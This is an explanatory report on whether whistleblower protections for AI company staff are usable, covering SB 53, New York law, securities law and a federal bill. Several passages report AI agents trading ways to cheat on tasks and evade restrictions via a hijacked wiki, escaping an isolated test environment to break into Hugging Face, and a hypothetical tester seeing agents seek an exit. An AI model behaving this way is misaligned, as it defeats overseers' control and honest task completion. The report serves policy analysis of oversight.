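# Are whistleblower protections for AI company employees usable, and are they used?

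## What whistleblower protection is and what makes it usable

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through their work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people, generally employees, who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing in an organisation. Retaliation is any harm that an employer imposes on someone for reporting wrongdoing or danger, such as dismissal, demotion or threats. A report that the law protects is called a protected disclosure, and whether a report qualifies depends on who made it, what it says and who received it.

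American states and the federal government have had whistleblower protection laws for decades. Staff at AI companies come under a mix of these older laws and a few new ones, including California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It is hard to tell whether this mix works, because a year without reports from staff could mean that they had nothing to report or that they were too afraid to speak up.

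### Why insiders matter

Most of what outsiders know about how an AI company builds and tests its models comes from the company's own disclosures, voluntary or required. Employees also see what the company doesn't disclose, such as test results for unreleased models, incidents that did no visible harm, and arguments over whether a launch is safe.

An incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, illustrates the gap. Starting in May 2026, a swarm of its AI agents (programs that act on their own) took over a German-language wiki for programmers and used it as a message board to trade ways to cheat on tasks and get around the company's restrictions. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) cites two people who said OpenAI officials knew for weeks and kept quiet. Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted a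 wider investigation but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false and said it had acted in good faith. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reports that the company admitted its incident reporting needs to improve.

Some of the information here came from outside researchers, who found the hijacking by searching the internet for stray agents and counted more than 15,000 edits. They could do that only because the agents had written on a public page. Outsiders can't find a bad test result that stays on the company's own machines.

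Mandatory reporting only partly fills this gap. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, some built on an unreleased model, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reviews the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois and concludes that arguably none of them required OpenAI to report the breach. Three of the four categories of reportable incidents require actual harm to people or property. The fourth requires, among other things, that the model deceived its developer and that the incident demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

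That leaves what companies volunteer and what employees report. Koch and two co-authors (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that under a voluntary regime a company shares only what it wants. Koch is an advocate who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, but the point about incentives doesn't depend on who makes it. In November, Allen (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. A regulator who looked only at released products could not have seen that.

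Insiders' contribution is easier to measure in other industries. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a figure of 40% of fraud surfaced through whistleblower protections, compared with 16.5% through internal audits. This is decent evidence that insiders see things auditors miss. It is weak evidence about how many AI dangers they would catch, because fraud is an easier case, in which money is missing and somebody has broken a law.

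### The parts of a whistleblower law

Any whistleblower protection law has to specify who may report, what they may report and to whom, what the employer may not do in return, and what the worker gets if the employer retaliates anyway.

Bommasani and colleagues note that most private-sector protections cover all of an organisation's employees. For AI, the open question is who else should be covered. Contractors test and label much of what goes into a model. Covering them makes companies more accountable but may require extra reporting channels. Ganz and Koch would also cover former employees, job applicants, board members and the outside firms that evaluate models. SB 53, by contrast, covers only a narrow group of staff.

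Which subjects a law covers probably matters more for AI than for any other industry. Many laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be clearly risky but legal. A broader test protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards*, a list compiled for congressional offices, also begins with a wide range of threats to the public interest.

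Even the broader test may fit AI badly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a worker may struggle to prove that a danger is substantial and specific, because experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are and when they might come. One proposal it mentions would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up lowers the chance of a catastrophe. This would protect more honest warnings, but it would also protect more mistaken ones and lead to more disclosures of trade secrets and security details.

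Protection also depends on who receives the report. An internal channel is a route inside the company, such as a hotline or a board committee; an external channel leads to a public authority, such as a state attorney general. Reports to anyone else are mostly unprotected. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers say they stayed within the mandates of their jobs. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) quoted Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI, who said that Californian law generally protects disclosures to government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. A memo that is protected when sent to the attorney general can therefore be grounds for dismissal when sent to a non-profit. Bullock thinks the line is probably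 in the right place. Ganz and Koch want broader protection in nearly every other area, but they also don't ask American legislators to protect disclosures to the public, because no US precedent exists.

Retaliation includes more than firing. Ganz and Koch list punitive transfers, reduced duties, withheld promotions, harassment and threats. Foreign employees who lose their jobs can also lose their visas, and with them the practical ability to stay in the country and fight the case.

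Remedies usually include reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal fees, and sometimes a court order that stops the punishment while the case runs. Without them, the rest of the statute is worth little to a worker. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, argues that few workers can afford to risk their livelihood for the public good, so the law has to give them a way to recover what they lose.

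### Contract terms and equity

An employee who is thinking about reporting has usually signed agreements that limit what she can say. A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, forbids her to disclose company information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticize the company, even when the criticism rests on public facts. For example, a former engineer bound only by an NDA may tell a newspaper that the company's managers are careless, judging by its published safety reports, but not if she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement.

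A statute can override both kinds of term for protected disclosures. But an employee usually has her contract at hand and not the statute, and she may not be able to tell which clauses a court would uphold. Staff with confidentiality agreements might worry about breaching them even when they talk to external reviewers checking the company's compliance, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people hold back lawful and useful speech because they fear the consequences.

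Pay in equity gives employees more reason to fear retaliation. Equity here means shares, options or share-like units, which typically vest (become the employee's own) in instalments over several years. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put the median pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. An engineer whom the company dismisses normally loses whatever has not vested. Vested equity can be hard to sell while the company is private, so she may depend on her former employer's goodwill for years. A warning that people take seriously may also reduce the value of her own holdings and her colleagues', and they may resent her for it.

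AI company employees can have a lot of equity at stake. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, though the company later backed down (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). If an Anthropic engineer with median compensation lost her job, a remedy that restored only salary would cover about half of her loss. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let her recover the equity too, but existing statutes do not say so explicitly, so she could not be sure of getting it back.

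### Four questions about any protection

People who argue about whether whistleblower protection "works" are often answering different questions: whether a protection exists, whether it is usable, whether it is used, and whether its use changes anything. A protection is usable if a worker with a real concern is covered by it, knows about it, can reach the reporting channel and has reason to trust it. It is used if people have made reports or brought claims under it.

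Suppose a state passes a law protecting AI workers who report dangerous models to a new state office. At a company of 2,000 people, the law covers only 100, nobody has told those 100, and the office's web form is hard to find. The protection exists, but for nearly everyone it is not usable. Four people still use it in the first year, all of them with private lawyers and new jobs already lined up. The office employs nobody who can read a test log, so it files the four reports and does nothing. A minister could truthfully announce that the state has a whistleblower law and that people are using it, even though most workers cannot use it and the reports led to no action.

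The gap between the first two answers is common outside AI. The International Bar Association's *Are whistleblowing laws working?* (2021), written with the Government Accountability Project, examined the records of whistleblower laws in 38 countries. According to a summary by Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, 48 countries had a standalone national law, up from none in 1978, but whistleblowers too often found that rights that looked impressive on paper gave them minimal protection.

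### From a concern to an outcome

Legal guides tend to skip much of what has to go right before the law protects a whistleblower. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), a guide to SB 53, describes a hypothetical engineer, developer and security analyst who each spot a problem and report it, and the law then protects them.

Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body, and they find it unclear whether current law would protect that person. We will call this employee Ruth. She runs tests on unreleased models, and over two weeks she sees agents in several runs looking for a way out of their isolated environment. She notices this because she can read the logs and knows what an ordinary run looks like. Her team plans a larger test in the same environment next month.

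Next she has to know that a law might help. The policy brief *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* argues that patchy state laws leave AI staff unsure whether they are protected, and that this uncertainty deters them from speaking up. Lack of awareness may also explain why two American financial regulators' whistleblower programmes started slowly, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which examines cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020.

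Even if Ruth finds the law, it may not cover her. A statute limited to violations wouldn't help her, because she cannot name a rule that anyone has broken. Under a danger test, she must argue that an escape that hasn't happened yet is a substantial and specific danger. Reporting bad test results is also part of her job, and Ganz and Koch warn that an employer can claim such "duty speech" is ordinary work, not whistleblowing.

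A whistleblower needs at least one reporting channel, and probably two, one inside the organisation and one outside. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample went first to someone inside the organisation, and by their last report at least 83% had gone outside. Companies also have a reason to make the internal channel work, because good channels could act as a pressure valve, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests.

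An employee may not trust the channel. In the 30 cases Beri and Baker studied, at least 43% of whistleblowers feared retaliation, at least 47% felt social pressure, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act, though all of them went ahead. Ganz and Koch call doubt that anyone would act the primary deterrent. The 30 cases don't show how the three concerns rank, because missing data make their possible ranges overlap almost completely.

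Ruth files a written report. Anonymity would not help her much, since only six people saw those runs. Someone with the right expertise now has to read the report, because an office that cannot tell an escape attempt from a software bug will do no more than acknowledge receiving it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* urges California's agencies to get access to specialists for this purpose.

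Usable protection also has to let the whistleblower keep her job. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases, unjust dismissal in 20–30% and career damage in 43–57%. Those rates probably overstate the danger to an ordinary whistleblower, because the sample came from lists of notable whistleblowers, which leave out people whose managers fixed the problem and thanked them.

Moderate losses at each step compound quickly. If each of the eight steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, about 17 concerns in 100 would get through all of them (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). In practice the steps are not independent, because Ruth's colleagues will watch what happens to her before they decide whether to trust the channel.

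| Step | Sign that it works | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Internal records show that staff flagged a problem before it caused an incident | Outsiders find the problem first, and no internal record mentions it |
| Knowing the law | Staff in an anonymous survey can name the law and a channel | Staff signed the notice of their rights and still answer "don't know" |
| Being covered | A lawyer can give a firm yes from the job description and the draft report | Courts reject claims over job title or subject before they hear the facts |
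| Finding a channel | A trial message reaches a named person who replies | Staff with concerns cannot say where they would send them |
| Trusting it | Current staff report, and some give their names | Reports come mainly from people who have already left |
| Reporting | The recipient holds a dated report | Leavers describe concerns in exit interviews that they never filed |
| Being answered | The reply states what the recipient checked and what changed | An acknowledgement arrives, then nothing |
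| Keeping the job | A year on, the reporter's pay and duties match those of comparable colleagues | Dismissals or resignations cluster soon after reports |

Most of these signs are visible only inside the company. Outsiders can read court rulings and, where an agency publishes them, counts of reports. But exit interviews, staff surveys and promotion records belong to the employer, which has little reason to publish them.

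## Which AI workers and which warnings US law covers today

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI workers, so someone like Ruth, the tester who saw agents looking for a way out of their isolated environment, depends mostly on state labour law. California's law matters most because so many AI companies are headquartered there, and New York's is broader. Federal securities law can also help when a safety problem means a company has misled its investors.

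In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a right to warn about advanced AI. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help the signers because the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. SB 53 lets some staff in California report certain dangers that don't break any law. It also makes some kinds of carelessness illegal, so any employee can report them.

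### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report a violation of law. An employee is protected even if she is wrong, as long as she had "reasonable cause to believe" that her information showed a violation. She can report to a government agency, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

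California's attorney general also runs a hotline for tips about violations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) notes that the attorney general must refer calls to the right authority and keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The hotline rule doesn't require confidentiality after that review, but LawAI overstates the gap when it writes that the external channels have no confidentiality requirement.

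The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued in 2025 that existing law was enough for AI, in a joint letter quoted in the California Legislature's (2025) analysis for the Assembly vote. They objected to a special standard for one industry and wanted protection to stay tied to illegal acts so that everyone knows what counts. They were right that this is clearer, since an employee can look up a rule, whereas researchers may disagree about whether an experiment is dangerous. But they wrongly claimed that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law about fraud, protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health. Under existing law, an engineer who believed that a model could help someone build a weapon had to find a rule that her employer had broken in order to be protected.

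### What SB 53 adds

The whistleblower chapter of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This total includes later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including providing an anonymous internal reporting channel.

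An employee may not know whether her company has crossed the threshold, since companies rarely publish these numbers. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. That list is probably longer now.

**Who may report.** The new protection for warnings of danger belongs to "covered employees", whom the Act defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A critical safety incident is one of the following:

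- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this causes death, injury or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

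It is unclear how many people this covers. LawAI notes that almost anyone in information security helps prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading would cover a substantial share of the staff. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely covered but expects that a court may have to decide, so an employee has to guess whether she is covered before she reports.

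A covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

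Some very large harms fall outside this definition. If a chatbot had 200 million users and its bad medical advice killed one in a million of them, the 200 deaths wouldn't count, because they would be separate incidents and bad medical advice isn't on the list. LawAI notes that a cyberattack a model carries out at a human's direction doesn't count either, however much damage it does. The Act also excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information that is publicly available in similar form elsewhere.

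Ruth's case is borderline. Agents that try to leave a test environment are trying to evade control, so her case fits the pathway. She would still need reasonable cause to believe that an escape could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it easier to argue that an escape is foreseeable, but it is little evidence of whether the damage would be that large.

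The law protects warnings made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The list of recipients for warnings of danger omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. LawAI also notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, so a protected warning can reach nobody with the power to act on it.

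A frontier developer may not punish covered employees for making these reports, or make or enforce a policy or contract that prevents them from doing so. It also may not enter into a contract that stops them from reporting ordinary lawbreaking under section 1102.5.

The developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a permanent workplace notice (with equivalents for new and remote staff) or by sending a yearly written notice that each of them acknowledges. An employee who gets the yearly notice also learns that her employer considers her covered, which she can't learn from a posted notice.

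**Remedies.** An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The Act shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. While the case is pending, a court can order the company to stop the alleged retaliation if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The court must consider the chilling effect on colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

Lawyers disagree about whether whistleblowers can get damages under SB 53, California's AI law. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and a proper deadline for suing. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, says covered employees may pursue damages for any harm suffered. SB 53's whistleblower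 chapter doesn't mention damages, but its remedies add to those in other California laws, so a court would probably award damages.

The public penalty for breaking the Labor Code's whistleblower rules is up to $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, so any real deterrent has to come from private lawsuits and court orders.

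Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, called the court-order provision a "layoff shield" because an employee who expects to lose her job could file a weak claim and block the layoff for months. This is a reasonable worry about any law with quick injunctions, but the employee still has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower rules, and the Act lets employers discipline or dismiss her for unrelated conduct. LawAI also notes that Californian employees who report violations of law could already seek the same kind of order. SB 53 extends it to a new kind of report.

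### How a broken promise becomes a violation

SB 53's transparency duties may protect more people than its whistleblower chapter does. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of any law, so anyone in the workforce can use it to report a company's breach of those duties. SB 53 confirms that employees outside the group covered by its whistleblower chapter keep this right.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and it must comply with that framework. Before 2026, a company that skipped a test it had promised to run had broken its word. If the promise is in the framework, the company has now also broken Californian law. An employee can also report that the company has:

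- made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages it;
- released a new model without the required transparency report;
- changed its framework materially without publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days;
- failed to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

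An employee who reports that her company concealed an incident must also reveal the incident. But companies' incident reports to the state are confidential, so she may not know whether her company has already filed one. LawAI thinks this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have filed a report, so that staff don't go to the attorney general about an incident the state already knows about.

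This could help Ruth more than the danger test does. A framework must cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Suppose Ruth's company has promised that if agents try to leave a test environment, it will suspend that environment until its security team has checked it. The larger test planned for next month would then break the promise, and Ruth could report it without estimating deaths or damage.

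Each company writes its own framework, which weakens the protection. An employee can check whether her company met a specific duty such as "We will suspend the environment," but a phrase like "we take appropriate measures" gives her almost nothing to report. A company can also drop a promise if it publishes the change and gives a reason. Promises made in interviews or blog posts count only if they are materially false or misleading, and reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

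The incident duties are also narrow, though that may change. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draft recommendations on expanded incident reporting and other measures. If California expands what companies must report, their staff will also be able to report more under the whistleblower chapter, even if its text doesn't change.

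### What legislators removed

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected many more people. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described a version that covered independent contractors and other outside collaborators. Early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, amendments narrowed the group to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that outside organisations that evaluate models also lost their protection at the last minute.

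The public record doesn't show who asked for this change. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details. His office acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and said that Anthropic had given technical assistance. The Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct correspondence with Wiener. The Legislature's analysis for the Assembly vote mentioned the removal of contractors, but it described the whistleblower rules as protecting "an employee" without mentioning that the bill now protected only employees with certain jobs.

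Several early supporters of SB 53 were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called its narrower scope concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove that a risk would cause enough damage. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with the laws for aviation, cars and railways, which it says protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard. This comparison is the critics' best evidence because it shows that broad protection is workable in industries that also have trade secrets and dangerous products.

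The Act protects covered employees who warn of a danger from a catastrophic risk, which by definition hasn't happened yet. The San Francisco Public Press's comparison table is therefore wrong to list reports made before harm occurs as "not protected". The confusion comes from the term "critical safety incident", which usually does require harm. That term determines which employees are covered and what companies must report, but it doesn't limit covered employees to reporting harm that has already happened. Rosenberg's crystal ball remark is also an exaggeration, since the employee needs reasonable cause for her belief, not proof. But she does have to estimate the size of a disaster, and LawAI fears that this alone will discourage people from reporting.

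Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that protecting too many people might lead to more unfair use of the protections, and that the group took the companies' concern about trade secrets seriously. The fear of unfair claims is hard to test without data. The concern about trade secrets is less convincing, because a contractor who sent the same facts to the same office would reveal no more than an employee would. SB 53 protects reports to managers and government, exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and requires the attorney general to weigh trade-secret risks before passing reports on.

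Wiener defended SB 53 by saying that it protects warnings about practices that may be legal, which he called a bold new step. This protection was new for AI workers in California, though other safety laws already offered it. Anthropic, which would have to comply with the bill, listed "clear whistleblower protections" among its features in a letter of support. The trade groups still opposed the whistleblower clauses after the cuts.

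### New York's broader test

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects workers in every industry who report a violation of law or an activity they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It doesn't list the ways the danger must arise or set a minimum number of deaths. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. The section also covers former employees and individuals working as independent contractors.

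Unlike California, New York normally requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. The requirement has exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent and serious or when she reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence.

New York's new AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the state will rely on its existing law to protect AI workers, so RAISE doesn't expand who may report, but it does add violations they can report. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and register with the state, which should remove some doubt about which companies the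 law covers. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) names Illinois as another state with a framework inspired by SB 53.

New York's test would suit Ruth better than California's because she could argue that an escaped agent threatens a hospital's computers without having to show that more than 50 people might die. But she would need to work in New York, because state labour laws generally protect people who work in that state. So two colleagues with the same job, one in San Francisco and one in Manhattan, can have different rights to report the same test result.

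### When securities law helps

Two federal laws protect people who report that a company has deceived investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of companies with publicly registered securities. It protects them when they report fraud against shareholders, other kinds of fraud named in the act, or violations of rules set by the federal stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Staff at Google, Meta and Microsoft in the United States have this protection because their companies or parent companies are listed on a stock exchange.

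The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers staff at private companies as well as public ones, since a private company can defraud the investors who buy its shares. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the act's protection against retaliation applies only to people who have reported to the SEC. An OpenAI employee who tells only her manager that the company misled investors can't rely on that protection. If a tip leads to penalties above $1 million, the whistleblower can also receive 10–30% of what the authorities collect.

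Under either law, the safety problem has to be a securities problem too. Suppose a company tells investors that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release, and an evaluator knows that it didn't test the last two. The evaluator may have a fraud to report if a reasonable investor would care about the missing tests. If the company instead admits that its models could be dangerous and that it hasn't tested them, it hasn't deceived anyone, even though the danger may be just as great.

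A stock-market listing therefore extends legal protection for staff, but only partly. When SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in 2026, lists its shares, xAI's staff come under Sarbanes-Oxley. Anthropic's filing for a listing doesn't by itself bring its staff under that law, which applies once a company has registered shares under the Securities Exchange Act or has to file regular reports with the SEC. A registration statement that hasn't taken effect meets neither condition. But the filing makes many claims to investors, including some about safety, and staff who know that one is false can report it to the SEC under Dodd-Frank before the shares start trading. Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor Dodd-Frank would protect a warning about a grave danger that the company has honestly disclosed.

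### When reporting danger is the job

Safety testers like Ruth also face the duty-speech argument, that a warning isn't protected if giving it was part of the job. The best-known ruling against protecting such speech is *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), in which the Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. That ruling doesn't decide what a whistleblower statute covers, but an employer can make a similar argument when the statute doesn't address the question.

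California's section 1102.5 rules out the argument because it protects reports of violations whether or not reporting them is part of the employee's job. New York's section 740 contains similar words, but SB 53's protection for warnings of danger does not. A court would probably still protect warnings given as part of the job, because SB 53 covers only people whose job concerns these risks, and excluding those warnings would leave very little to protect. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally. But Ruth's lawyer would have to argue this, while a lawyer for a colleague who reported a broken promise could cite explicit statutory language.

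### Five people and two warnings

Two warnings show how these laws work together. In the first, a large developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test each new model for help with biological weapons, then releases one without the test. In the second, the company has kept every promise, but an unreleased model gives expert-level instructions for spreading a pathogen, and nothing in the framework prevents its release next week.

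**A safety evaluator** on the company's staff can make both reports in California. The warning about the pathogen fits one of the pathways the law lists, and the pathogen could plausibly kill more than 50 people. The company's best reply would be that the same instructions are already online, which would take the risk outside the law's definition.

**An engineer outside safety**, such as one who builds the billing system, can report the missing test under section 1102.5. California law probably doesn't protect him if he reports the pathogen results after seeing them on a shared screen. An engineer who guards the model's weights against theft is more likely to be protected, because that work may make her a covered employee. In New York, both engineers could report either problem.

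**An outside contractor who tests models** may know as much as the evaluator. LawAI reads California law as excluding contractors, though it thinks someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that she is an employee. That argument is easier to make in California than in most states, because its usual test treats a worker as an employee unless the company shows that she is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and runs an independent trade. Testing models is part of an AI developer's usual business. But the test has exceptions, and a court would have to find that the contractor was an employee before it considered her warning.

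Many outside testers are employees of specialist firms. California law protects them from retaliation by their employer if they report a violation, but it doesn't stop the developer from cancelling the firm's contract. Ganz and Koch warn that non-disclosure agreements can also prohibit these firms from taking a concern to a regulator. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives individuals immunity from trade-secret claims when they report a suspected violation of law to the government in confidence. It doesn't stop the developer from ending the work either, and it offers little help when the danger they want to report breaks no law.

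**A data annotator**, who labels or grades a model's answers, has the same problem with employment status. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to check their suppliers' practices, because California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies jointly responsible for one worker. These rules may help an annotator who reports a broken promise. They help less if she reports a danger that breaks no law, because she would also have to show that she is responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. An annotator who grades answers about pathogens could try to show this. Many annotators live outside the United States and couldn't use these state laws.

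**A former employee** who lost her job because she reported while still employed is the standard case for these laws. Someone who reports after leaving is in a weaker position. She has no job to win back, though the company may still sue her or interfere with her shares. SB 53 doesn't mention former employees. Its ban on enforcing restrictive contracts might help her if she signed hers while in a covered role, but the text is unclear. New York's law expressly names former employees.

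We assume in the table that each person reports to the attorney general. For New York, we also assume that the RAISE Act is in force, that the broken promise violates it, and that the worker has told the employer first.

| Worker | Broken promise, California | Lawful grave danger, California | Either warning, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator on staff | Yes | Yes, if it meets the catastrophic-risk test | Yes |
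| Engineer outside safety | Yes | Probably not; security staff have an argument | Yes |
| Outside contractor testing models | Freelancer: only if legally an employee. Testing firm's staff: only against their own firm | Freelancer: only if legally an employee in a covered role. Testing firm's staff: no | Freelancer: yes. Testing firm's staff: only against their own firm |
| Data annotator | Same as for the outside contractor | Almost certainly not | Same as for the outside contractor |
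| Former employee reporting after leaving | Unclear | Unclear, and only after a covered role | Yes |

In California, an employee's protection can therefore depend on how she words her warning. The billing engineer is probably unprotected if he writes that the new model could help someone start an epidemic, but section 1102.5 protects him if he reports that the release would break a specific provision of the company's framework. A good lawyer would tell him to read the framework before writing anything, but an engineer worried about a release next week may not have a lawyer yet and may have already sent the email.

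## What the federal bills would change

The proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would probably protect the billing engineer even if he wrote only that the new model could help someone start an epidemic. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Senate version, S.1792, on 15 May 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsor the House version, H.R.3460. Neither has become law.

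### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect

The bill would let people report two kinds of problem. One, an "AI security vulnerability", is any security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. An engineer who finds that a former contractor can still open a model's weight files could report this without showing that anyone has taken them.

The bill defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It has no equivalent of SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold.

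Current and former employees and independent contractors would qualify for protection, whatever their job. Almost anyone in business who pays them for work would count as an employer, regardless of computing power or revenue. A nurse could therefore report that her hospital keeps using an AI system that misjudges which patients are urgent.

Workers covered by the bill may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. They may also tell a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe can investigate or act. As under SB 53, they need only reasonably believe that they have seen a reportable problem. The bill doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside organisations, so it wouldn't have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 if they did share confidential information with an outside group.

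An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under rules that the bill takes from an aviation safety law. She would have to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. If the department hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days, and the delay isn't due to her bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial.

S.1792 would give an employee six years to sue, or three years from when she learns the key facts, with a limit of ten years in all. But she must first complain to the department, and the aviation law allows only 90 days for that complaint. The bill sets no other deadline for this step, so the 90 days would seem to apply. An employee who has heard only about the six years could lose her claim by missing the earlier deadline.

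A whistleblower who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal and expert fees. No contract can waive these rights. Until she has used the bill's procedure, her employer also cannot hold her to an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration, where a paid arbitrator decides the case, usually in closed hearings.

### Where the bill stands

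Grassley introduced the Senate bill with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups later wrote in support, including the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Encode AI.

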